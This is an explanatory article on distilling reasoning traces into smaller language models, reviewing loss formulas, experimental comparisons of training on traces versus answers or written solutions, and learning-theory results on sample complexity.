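# Distilling reasoning traces: why step-by-step solutions transfer capability and why developers hide them

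## Reasoning traces, final answers and distillation

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it replies. This written work is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Distillation is the practice of training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's answers alone or from the traces that led to them. On hard problems, traces usually transfer far more of the teacher's ability than answers alone. Most companies that sell access to advanced reasoning models now withhold the traces and show customers something shorter.

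That "something shorter" comes in several forms, and studies of distillation do not all mean the same one.

### Four outputs for one problem

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) uses the following problem as an example, with output from GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model. Given the vectors *a* = (1, 2) and *b* = (−3, 2), for which number *k* does *ka* + *b* point in the same direction as *a* − 3*b*, or in the opposite direction? The table lists the four things a model can write in response. The lengths are rough estimates in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones.

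| Output | Content for this problem | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | *k* = −1/3 | under 10 tokens |
| Reasoning summary | A plan in the first person: work out the two vectors, set up a proportion, solve it. No intermediate results. | 90 tokens |
| Written solution | *ka* + *b* = (*k* − 3, 2*k* + 2) and *a* − 3*b* = (10, −4). Parallel vectors have proportional components, so (*k* − 3)/10 = (2*k* + 2)/(−4), which gives −24*k* = 8 and *k* = −1/3. | 200 tokens |
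| Reasoning trace | The same steps at much greater length, with a restatement of the question, second thoughts and checks | probably 1,000 tokens or more |

GPT-5.4 mini's traces are not public, so the one that Zhang and colleagues print is a reconstruction by a second model. It reads like a real one. An early step includes the remark "Hmm, directions here matter," and the answer of −1/3 is followed by "Wait, let me check if there are other possibilities." The concern is that the multiplier between the two vectors is negative, which is fine because the question allows opposite directions. The written solution includes neither the concern nor its resolution.

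Traces for harder problems are much longer. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model (anyone can download its parameters) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 6,100 tokens per trace on Zhang and colleagues' mixed set of mathematics, science and programming questions. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries have a median length of 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the hidden trace. The researchers could calculate that fraction because OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens and so reports their number. Trace length also varies by model. *TRACE* (2026) reports means from 503 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B, though not all on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1's mean was 2,773 on one set of questions and 3,903 on another.

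How much of that length a model needs depends on the problem. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) stopped a small model, Qwen3-4B, after a fixed number of reasoning tokens and made it answer. With 512 tokens, it solved 83% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 45% of MATH500, a set of competition problems. With 4,096 tokens, it solved 94% of GSM8K and 88% of MATH500.

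Papers on distillation use the word "answer" in different ways. Zhang and colleagues call the whole 200-token derivation for the vector problem the "final answer", so their "answer-only" students train on text that already contains steps. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use "final answer" for the bare result that follows a series of steps. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) likewise uses "answer-only" for training on bare final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper, uses "summary" for the part of the reply after the trace, and in the finished model this summary is a written solution.

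Comparing traces with bare final answers measures the value of having any working at all, while comparing them with written solutions measures what the long, untidy version adds to a tidy one. A big effect in the first comparison is little guide to the size of the effect in the second.

### How a student learns from a trace

Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by sampling a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Supervised fine-tuning uses these probabilities to train an existing model. The developer gives the model a question and a desired response, then computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the response given the tokens before it. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to raise those probabilities.

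The quantity that the optimiser pushes down is the loss, the negative logarithm of each probability, summed over the text. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Write *x* for the question, *r* for the teacher's trace, *y* for the teacher's answer and *P* for the student's probabilities. For one example, the trace-distillation loss in Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, is −log *P*(*r*, *y* | *x*). Token by token, this is

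$$L_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \; - \; \sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid x, r, y_{<j})$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for all the trace tokens before the one in question. Drop the trace and this remains:

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The second formula drops the first sum, which held more than 99% of the terms for a 6,000-token trace and a ten-token final answer. The terms for the answer also change, because the student can no longer condition on *r*. In the vector problem, the student now has to make −1/3 probable immediately after the question. After training, a student trained on traces writes a trace before answering, while one trained on bare answers replies immediately. If *y* is a written solution, the second formula still includes a couple of hundred tokens of steps.

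In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models of various sizes on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits. They compared training on answers alone with training on answers preceded by working, which they call a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the answer-only target is "8 6", with a space so that each digit forms its own token. The scratchpad target first goes through the columns (9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0) and then gives the same answer. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed even at a billion parameters, the largest size tested. But when models were trained on only 374 problems to predict the output of real Python programs, the model that wrote out its working got 5% right and the model that answered directly got 10%.

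Students trained on traces without the final answers can fail to answer when asked. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained students only on a teacher's reasoning about how it would summarise a court opinion. When asked for a summary, the students often produced more reasoning instead.

Developers also filter the traces. They usually keep an example only if the teacher's final answer matches the known correct one, a rule that Kajitsuka and colleagues include in their definition. A trace can pass this test even if one of its intermediate steps is wrong.

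### From probabilities to text

Distillation was originally a way to compress a large neural network, or a group of networks, into a small one that takes less computation to run, and it had nothing to do with reasoning or even text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and trained the small network, or student, on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. An image classifier that recognises a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to the wrong labels, and it gives "garbage truck" a far larger one than "carrot". Those ratios hold information about how the teacher generalises, which a bare label leaves out. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained by itself, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

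A student can't match the teacher's probability for every possible sentence, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. For machine translation, Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, instead had the teacher translate every sentence in the training set, kept the best translation that a search could find, and trained the student on it as if a human had written it. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality, even though the one translation kept for each sentence held only 1% to 2% of the teacher's total probability.

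Anyone who distils a hosted model, which runs on its owner's servers and is used over the internet, more or less has to do the same. Kajitsuka and colleagues give two reasons: proprietary models often do not return their token probabilities, and different model families split text into tokens differently, so the teacher's probabilities would not line up with the student's even if they were available. Training on plain text avoids both problems, but it provides only one token at each position, whereas soft targets would provide a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A developer can recover some of the missing information by asking the teacher the same question many times.

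### From prompts to DeepSeek-R1

For a while, the easiest way to get a model to show its working was to prompt for it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that very large models solved many more word problems when the question followed eight worked examples, which the models imitated. In one example, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and three short sentences of working lead to the answer, 11. The paper acknowledges that this working resembles a solution, but calls it a "chain of thought" because it comes before the answer and mimics the process of finding it. The method helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

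The next step was to have large models write the chains and to train small models on them. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) prompted GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface with "Let's think step by step", discarded the chains that ended in a wrong answer, and fine-tuned much smaller models on the rest. Compared with fine-tuning on answers alone, this raised the accuracy of a student with 6.7 billion parameters from 15% to 33% on one set of arithmetic problems, MultiArith, but lowered it from 21% to 13% on another, SVAMP, and from 76% to 57% on common-sense questions. Training on up to 64 different chains per question raised the two arithmetic scores to 53% and 30%.

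In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister, Mallinson and colleagues did much the same with Google's PaLM as the teacher, and raised an 11-billion-parameter student's score on GSM8K from 8% to 22%. They also gave the teacher the correct answer before it wrote its chain, which let it correct small mistakes. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues trained the student on two separate tasks, giving a label and writing a justification for it, using a weighted sum of the two losses. After training, the student could give the label alone, so in that study the reasoning helped even when the student didn't write it out at test time. According to *TraceForge* (2026), Orca learned from larger models' explanation traces.

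All these teachers had picked up their reasoning from ordinary training and a well-chosen prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, got its reasoning from reinforcement learning, and this needs no text to copy. The model makes its own attempts at a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek drew 16 attempts per question and compared each score with the average of its group:

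$$A_i = \frac{\text{score}_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update pushes the model towards everything it wrote in the correct attempts, including the traces. This requires an answer that a program can check, but not a worked solution.

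During this training, the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its traces grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternatives. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added rounds of supervised fine-tuning for R1. One round used about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, which the company produced by sampling several attempts at each problem and keeping the correct ones. The mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens.

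DeepSeek then fine-tuned and released smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, using about 800,000 samples that R1 had helped to produce. By the company's account, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) repeats, these models outperformed the small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. R1's traces were fully visible, so other developers could collect them too. A year later, Silvestri and Cetin describe the standard pipeline as one in which a teacher model generates prompts, traces and answers for a smaller model.

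The chains of thought that students were trained on in 2022 were a few clean sentences, much like a written solution, while an R1 trace runs to thousands of tokens and is full of checks and abandoned attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written solutions are often poor training targets because they leave out reflection and verification. If that is right, results from the early papers probably understate what a modern trace can transfer, at least to a student large enough to use it.

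## How much more a student model learns from traces than from answers

The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 74.9% of the school word problems in GSM8K after training on a teacher's reasoning traces, but 6.1% after training on the same teacher's final answers alone. Ma and colleagues report these figures in an appendix to their paper on rewriting traces as a defence against distillation. They tested whether a distiller could get around the defence by discarding the traces and training only on the answers, and found that this worked no better than training on the rewritten traces.

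A gap of 69 points can have several causes. Traces may teach the student an ability it lacked. They may teach it to reason at length, which would by itself help on hard problems. Or they may just avoid the harm of training on bare answers, which teaches the student to reply without working through the problem. Distinguishing these causes requires at least the student's score before training, which many papers on distillation omit.

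### Traces against bare final answers

The teacher in Ma and colleagues' experiment was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and solved 88.8% of GSM8K. The researchers trained three students, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, on 70% of each benchmark's training questions. During testing, a student could write up to 1,024 tokens on a GSM8K problem and 2,048 on one from MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers then appended the start of a final-answer line and let the student write up to 32 more tokens, so that it had to give an answer.

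The paper gives no scores for these students before training, but other reports include scores for the same base models (models that have had only general training on text). *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a competing small model, has scores for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) has Qwen's own, somewhat higher figures. The table combines these scores with Ma and colleagues' results. Llama-3.2-3B has no "before" score because *SmolLM2* covers only models of one to two billion parameters.

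| Benchmark | Student | Before training | After final answers only | After traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 7.6% | 4.2% | 30.1% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | – | 5.2% | 57.7% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.7–68.5% | 6.1% | 74.9% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 3.3% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | – | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.3–35.0% | 10.4% | 44.2% |

On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B could do little before training. Training on traces roughly quadrupled its score, while training on bare answers lowered it by about three points, so nearly all of the gap between the two methods came from what the traces added. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve most of the problems. Traces raised its score by between 6 and 13 points, and bare answers lowered it by around 60. On MATH, traces raised the Qwen student's score by about 10 points and bare answers lowered it by about 24.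 The most dramatic result in the study, the drop from 74.9% to 6.1%, therefore mostly reflects how much bare answers can harm a capable student.

That split depends on the students' scores before training, which are uncertain. *SmolLM2* put several worked examples in the prompt, while Ma and colleagues tested their students without any. How a model picks its tokens matters even more. *How Low Can You Go*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning with very few parameters, reports that the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 56.3% on GSM8K when it always takes its most probable next token (greedy decoding) but only 22.6% when it samples at random. Ma and colleagues also sampled, though at a setting that favours more likely tokens. If 22.6% were the right baseline, traces would have added 52 points and bare answers would have removed 16. I would guess that the truth lies between the two estimates, but nobody seems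 to have given the untrained students exactly the same test.

The harm probably comes more from the model learning to reply at once than from a loss of knowledge. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines a similar failure in models that already reason. The researchers fine-tuned four small reasoning models on ordinary replies, which contained explanations but no separate trace, and checked every 100 training steps how often the models still wrote a complete trace before answering. They treat the collapse as something a developer might reduce with light changes to the training pipeline, which would make little sense if the models had lost the underlying ability.

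### Traces against written solutions

Few people who distil a commercial model would train on bare answers, since the model also shows them a written solution. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared training on traces with training on such solutions. The teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model whose reasoning mode can be switched off. It answered every training prompt once with reasoning on and once with it off. One set of students learned from the replies written with reasoning off, and the other from the traces followed by replies. For one problem about a limit, the reply without a trace is 1,417 characters long and includes the main steps, while the version with a trace is 11,225 characters long.

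The students were Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, and the main training set had 1.3 million general prompts. Each cell below gives the average score after training on ordinary replies, then after training on traces.

| Student (parameters) | Open-ended mathematics | Open-ended general tasks | Multiple-choice general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 → 22.4 | 24.9 → 41.3 | 49.6 → 43.5 |
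| 1.5 billion | 24.1 → 43.7 | 37.0 → 60.5 | 65.2 → 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 → 55.4 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 72.0 → 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 → 66.3 | 56.4 → 70.4 | 79.1 → 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 → 74.7 | 66.1 → 74.2 | 82.3 → 90.4 |
| Teacher | 92.1 | 84.4 | 95.4 |

For students of 1.5 billion parameters and up, traces added between 15 and 21 points on open-ended mathematics. That is far less than 69, but still enough that the 3-billion-parameter student with traces did better than the 14-billion-parameter student without them. Since the ordinary replies already contain steps, little of this gap can come from students leaving out intermediate steps.

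Some of the 15 to 21 points could reflect more accurate answers in the trace set. Boizard and colleagues argue that the two sets differ only in the format of the training text, because the same teacher wrote both. But a teacher usually gets more hard problems right with its reasoning mode on, so the traces probably came with better answers as well.

The subject of the training prompts also matters. When 300,000 mathematics prompts replaced the general ones, students trained on traces still scored higher on open-ended mathematics than those trained on ordinary replies, from 1.5 billion parameters upwards, and by 15 points at the largest size. On open-ended general tasks, they scored lower at every size. The smallest student scored 8.2 with traces and 31.8 with ordinary replies to the same prompts, while the largest scored 69.2 with traces and 70.8 with ordinary replies. Across both training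 sets and all the task types, traces produced the higher score in 28 of 40 comparisons.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Someone who has only final answers can use them to check the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1. This can work better than training the student to write the answers. A fair test of what traces add would therefore compare training on traces with reinforcement learning that uses answers as checks.

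DeepSeek ran such a comparison in its paper on R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on R1's outputs and another directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Boizard and colleagues' summary of the results, the distilled copy averaged 71.55 across the benchmarks and the reinforcement-learning copy averaged 58.45. The distilled copy led by 25.6 points on the 2024 AIME competition (72.6% to 47.0%), but by only 2.7 points on MATH500 (94.3% to 91.6%), where both copies were close to the ceiling.

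Mistral, a French developer, made a similar comparison with its 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller difference, 60.71 to 58.91. The companies used different students, teachers and benchmarks, so no single factor explains why one gap is 13 points and the other is 2. My first guess is that Mistral's teacher was weaker, because a student that copies traces inherits whatever the teacher's own reinforcement learning achieved, and R1 is a very large model.

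Taken with the 6.1% from the previous experiment, both results show that final answers are nearly useless as text to imitate but quite valuable for marking the student's own attempts. Learning from marked attempts requires the student to generate many of them for every problem, and most are wrong early on. Boizard and colleagues cite reports from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral that small models learn less this way, and less efficiently, than they do from a strong teacher's traces.

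### Longer reasoning or better reasoning

A student model trained on traces writes much more at test time than one trained on ordinary replies, 7 to 15 times as much in Boizard and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps the extra length explains the whole gain, and training the student to write more of any kind of text would help it as much.

Some of their other results suggest that length isn't the whole effect. When they trained students on a shuffled mixture of traces and ordinary replies, with traces making up between 25% and 50%, the students kept writing short replies but improved substantially on mathematics. So part of what the traces taught did not depend on writing long traces at test time. Above 50%, students switched to long reasoning everywhere. The researchers also tried cutting off long traces to save computation, expecting most of those to be failures anyway. Wrong answers did come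 with traces 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, but stopping early reduced accuracy as much as it reduced computation, so length does help.

*Learning to Reason* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, fine-tuning 12-billion-parameter models on traces from either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The two groups of students reached similar accuracy, although those trained on R1 traces wrote about four times as many tokens.

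The habit can even hurt performance. *ReJump* (2025) breaks traces down into the partial solutions a model tries and the jumps it makes between them. Distilled models explored and checked more than their base models, but they also overthought and forgot more. The extra exploration suits Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, which mostly requires search. On MATH500, where a single careful solution is usually enough, a distilled model could do worse than its base model.

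Higher accuracy does not guarantee sounder steps either. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) graded individual reasoning steps on medical questions before and after distillation. On 784 questions that the base and distilled models both answered correctly, 22.1% of the base model's steps contained an error, compared with 37.5% of the distilled model's, excluding steps too uncertain to call. On questions that both got wrong, the error rates were 49.4% and 74.8%. The distilled model had apparently learned to choose the right option more often without learning to justify it properly. This is one audit in one field, and medical multiple choice leaves more room for right answers with bad reasons than competition mathematics does, but it is a reason not to assume that every gain in accuracy reflects a transfer of reasoning.

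### New ability or old ability drawn out

In early 2025, two papers reported gains that seemed to need very few traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) did much the same with about 800 carefully chosen examples. According to *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), such models reach 89% on MATH500, against 81.4% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model.

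Ye and colleagues concluded that a model already has the knowledge it needs for competition mathematics from its original training, and that it can learn from 1,000 examples how to use that knowledge over a long chain of steps. The starting scores in the *s1* paper support this. The Qwen model solved 84% of MATH500 before training on traces and 93% afterwards. Its score on the harder AIME problems rose more, from 27% to 50%, and reached 57% when the researchers forced it to keep thinking for longer.

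In 2026, Kajitsuka and colleagues replicated an earlier set of distillation experiments and added the missing scores from before training. The students were Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that had already been through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Each learned from about 5,000 MATH problems with a teacher's reasoning. In most configurations, distillation lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks. This is roughly what one would expect if traces mainly draw out abilities a student already has, and the developer had already drawn them out. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open. They found less damage when training made fewer updates, so overtraining may be part of the cause.

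The dispute has a sharper test, which is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 92%, but if *p* is zero, the chance stays at zero. So training that only makes rare successes common will greatly raise the score for one attempt but barely raise the score for 256, while training that adds new abilities should raise both.

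The second score can even fall. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 50%, but its score with 256 attempts falls to 50%, because the untrained model would almost certainly have solved both problems in that many attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in practice in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base model throughout, which Yue and colleagues took as a sign that traces can give a student reasoning patterns it did not have.

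The base models may have reached some of their correct answers by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' rare successes by hand and found valid reasoning among them, which weakens this objection. The objection also applies mainly to their claim about reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses raise the base model's score, so they can't explain why the distilled model stayed ahead.

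*How Low Can You Go* supports the view that training can work by drawing out ability a model already has. It reports training large models by adjusting only 1 to 16 parameters, too few to store much mathematics. With 16, the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K rose from 64.9% to about 80%, but its greedy accuracy, 88.0% before training, did not improve. The training therefore did little more than make this model sample its most likely answer more often. The same method with up to four parameters moved Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by less than two points. None of this training used a teacher's traces, but it suggests that Qwen students are especially poor subjects for testing whether distillation adds new ability, because training can draw out so much that they already have. Unfortunately, a large share of distillation research uses Qwen students.

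Better evidence that traces can teach comes from tasks on which the student starts near zero. Kajitsuka and colleagues also used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied puzzles, and picked out 15 tasks on which the teachers led the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. In one of these, Dyck Languages, the model must complete a sequence of brackets by closing each one in the right order. After training on 90 correct examples from its teacher, a student with 1.5 billion parameters went from 1.0% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. All the models, including the untrained student, reasoned step by step because they had worked examples in the prompt, so merely picking up the habit of showing work can't explain the gain.

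It is less clear whether this rules out elicitation. Ninety examples is very few, and a language model may well have seen the procedure for tracking open brackets before. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not test what the untrained student could do with hundreds of attempts. It is also unclear why a strong teacher helps. Ho and colleagues found in 2022 that more accurate teachers produced more accurate students of the same size. This could be because the teacher's skill transfers, or because a more accurate teacher yields more correct examples. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave the students of a large and a small teacher the same problems on Dyck Languages, the average gap between them shrank from 18.5 points to 3.25.

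*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* suggests where traces might stop drawing out ability a student already has. It sorts the 2024 AIME problems by difficulty and tests how training on traces affects accuracy at each level. Training on 500 to 1,000 traces was enough for a model to solve the medium problems, mostly because it learned R1's style of reasoning. On the hard problems, additional traces helped less and less, and accuracy levelled off at around 65%. The hardest problems needed unconventional ideas, which more traces did not supply. Models have since gone far beyond that level, so it is not a limit on AI in general, but the pattern still seems informative for small students of a fixed size.

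I think both sides are right, but about different students. For a recent Qwen model on school or competition mathematics, traces mostly draw out abilities the model already has and make them more reliable. They do more for a student that starts near zero, such as Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K or the bracket task. Even so, Llama-3.2-1B's 30.1% doesn't prove that only traces could have supplied the ability, because *SmolLM2* lists Meta's own instruction-tuned version at 37.4%, and that version came out before DeepSeek-R1 existed. Whether traces add a skill or make an existing one reliable may not matter much to someone who wants a capable model, since a skill that shows up in one attempt in a hundred is of little use until something makes it reliable.

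### Tasks where traces add little

Traces help least on tasks that require little reasoning. On multiple-choice general questions, which mostly test recall and common sense, Boizard and colleagues' smallest student did worse with traces than with ordinary replies, and their 1.5-billion-parameter student did no better. Larger students gained 4 to 8 points. Traces also fail to help on some tasks that do require steps. Kajitsuka and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student counted the objects in a list correctly 82% of the time before distillation and 40% to 56% of the time afterward, depending on the teacher.

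The advantage also shrinks or disappears when the comparison is per unit of computation. Traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary replies, so a developer who skips them can train a larger student with the same computation. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary replies matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, with a fifth of the training computation. On open-ended mathematics, it matched a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on traces and took 1.6 times less computation to train. Traces became competitive only on open-ended tasks and with students of 7 billion parameters or more. In those cases, students that trained on ordinary replies first and on traces for only the last quarter of the data kept most of the gain with less computation.

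This matters to a developer with a fixed training budget, but less to someone who is copying a hosted model and can ask it only a limited number of questions, because the student still learns more from each trace than from each answer.

Training for reasoning can also weaken a student's other skills. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested models after fine-tuning on traces and after reinforcement learning, both on mathematics problems. Both methods improved reasoning but made the models slightly worse at following instructions.

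Summarisation is the clearest example of a task where training on answers is enough. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman had the open-weight model Qwen3-14B summarise 1,000 Canadian court opinions. They trained student models on the summaries, the traces, or both. They scored each student's summaries by the share of the arguments marked by legal experts that they covered.

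| Student | Before training | Summaries only | Traces only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.408 | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.631 | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.658 | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.777 |

All three kinds of training helped a great deal, and about equally. The two largest students beat their teacher's score of 0.738. Ten documents were enough for most of the improvement. The study covers only one dataset, one measure and one family of students, but the result makes sense because a 250-word summary already shows the outcome of every decision about what to include, whereas a bare answer such as −1/3 doesn't show how it was found.

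Hiding a model's traces does very little to protect its capability on work of this kind. GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model that does not reveal its traces, also served as a teacher. Training on its summaries alone raised the largest student's score from 0.658 to 0.741, almost the same as GPT-5-mini's own 0.742.

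## Why intermediate steps make a task easier to learn

Intermediate steps help a student model in three ways. A trace rules out more wrong methods than a bare answer, so the student needs fewer examples. The steps also divide a task into pieces small enough to learn through ordinary training. Finally, a student that has learned to write steps does more computation before it answers. The score gaps in the previous section could come from any mixture of these effects. Theorists have proved a version of each effect for simplified models, and the proofs give some idea of which tasks each applies to.

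### A model of step-by-step reasoning

Most of the recent theory builds on a model that Joshi, Vardi and colleagues introduced in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025). Its central object is a next-token generator, a function *f* that takes any string of tokens and returns one more token. Starting from a question *x*, the generator adds a token, reads the longer string, adds another, and continues for *T* steps:

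$$z_1 = f(x), \quad z_2 = f(x z_1), \quad \ldots, \quad z_T = f(x z_1 \cdots z_{T-1})$$

These *T* tokens are the trace, and the last one is the final answer. The same function *f* produces every token, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token. Unlike most language models in use, *f* is deterministic, so each question has exactly one trace.

The student starts with a family of candidate functions that includes the teacher's. It receives random questions with either the whole trace or only the final answer. In both cases, the test is whether the student gives the right final answer to a new question. The sample complexity is the number of examples that guarantees an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

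This number depends on how varied the family is. For functions that output a single bit, the usual measure of variety is the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of outputs. If *d* is 3, there are three inputs on which the family can produce all eight patterns, so knowing the outputs for two of them doesn't help predict the third. Learning to predict a single step takes on the order of *d*/ε examples, plus a term for the confidence level.

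### Longer reasoning can require more answers but not more traces

Joshi and colleagues proved that a student trained only on final answers needs at most on the order of *dT*/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor in ε, and that some families require a number proportional to *dT*. Training on traces reduces the factor of *T* to log *T*.

The difference comes from how many inputs to *f* the student has to consider. A trace gives the output of *f* on *T* inputs (*x*, then *xz*₁, and so on), so *n* traces provide *nT* examples of a single step. Without the trace, the student does not know which strings were the inputs to *f*, and if the tokens are bits, each question has up to 2^*T* possible continuations. On *N* inputs, a family with VC dimension *d* can produce at most about (e*N*/*d*)^*d* output patterns, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that count. Substituting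 *nT* for *N* gives a term of *d* log *T*, while substituting *n*2^*T* gives a term of *dT*.

In April 2026, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran removed the remaining log *T*, proving in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of traces needed does not depend on *T* if the family has a finite VC dimension. When the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in *T*.

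One of their families of functions shows how this happens. The teacher has a secret sequence of bits. Given the beginning of that sequence, it outputs the next bit, and given anything else, it outputs 0. Suppose *T* is 1,000, the secret sequence starts with 1,000 zeros and then becomes unpredictable, and each question is a string of between 1 and 1,000 zeros. The final answer to a question with *i* zeros is bit number *i* + 1,000 of the sequence. Each question has its own answer bit, so one answer gives no information about another, and a student that sees only answers has to learn each one separately. The trace for that question contains every bit from number *i* + 1 to number *i* + 1,000, which includes the answers to all the shorter questions.

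The table shows how many examples a student needs for an expected error rate of 5%, if all *T* questions are equally likely and the student guesses any bit it has not seen.

| Steps (*T*) | Final answers needed | Traces needed | Tokens in those traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 230 | 9 | 900 |
| 1,000 | about 2,300 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | about 23,000 | 9 | 90,000 |

The last column matters because the theorems are stated in examples, not tokens. At 1,000 steps, a student with traces needs about 250 times fewer examples, but those traces contain about four times as many tokens in total as the one-token answers. Traces therefore help much more when the number of questions is limited than when the amount of training text is. The previous section showed the same trade-off, with traces losing much of their advantage when compared per unit of training computation.

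This family is artificial, and it shows only that the number of answers can grow linearly with *T*. If a stretch of *T* bits never contains more than about √*T* that can vary, the number grows like √*T* instead. Hanneke and colleagues used this idea to produce every growth rate that never falls as *T* grows and for which the number for *T*₁ + *T*₂ steps is at most the sum of the numbers for *T*₁ and *T*₂ steps. They also proved that no single measure of a family's complexity can both identify the families with slower-than-linear growth and put a useful limit on how many answers those families need. The general theory therefore can't provide an estimate of how many examples traces would save on, for instance, competition mathematics.

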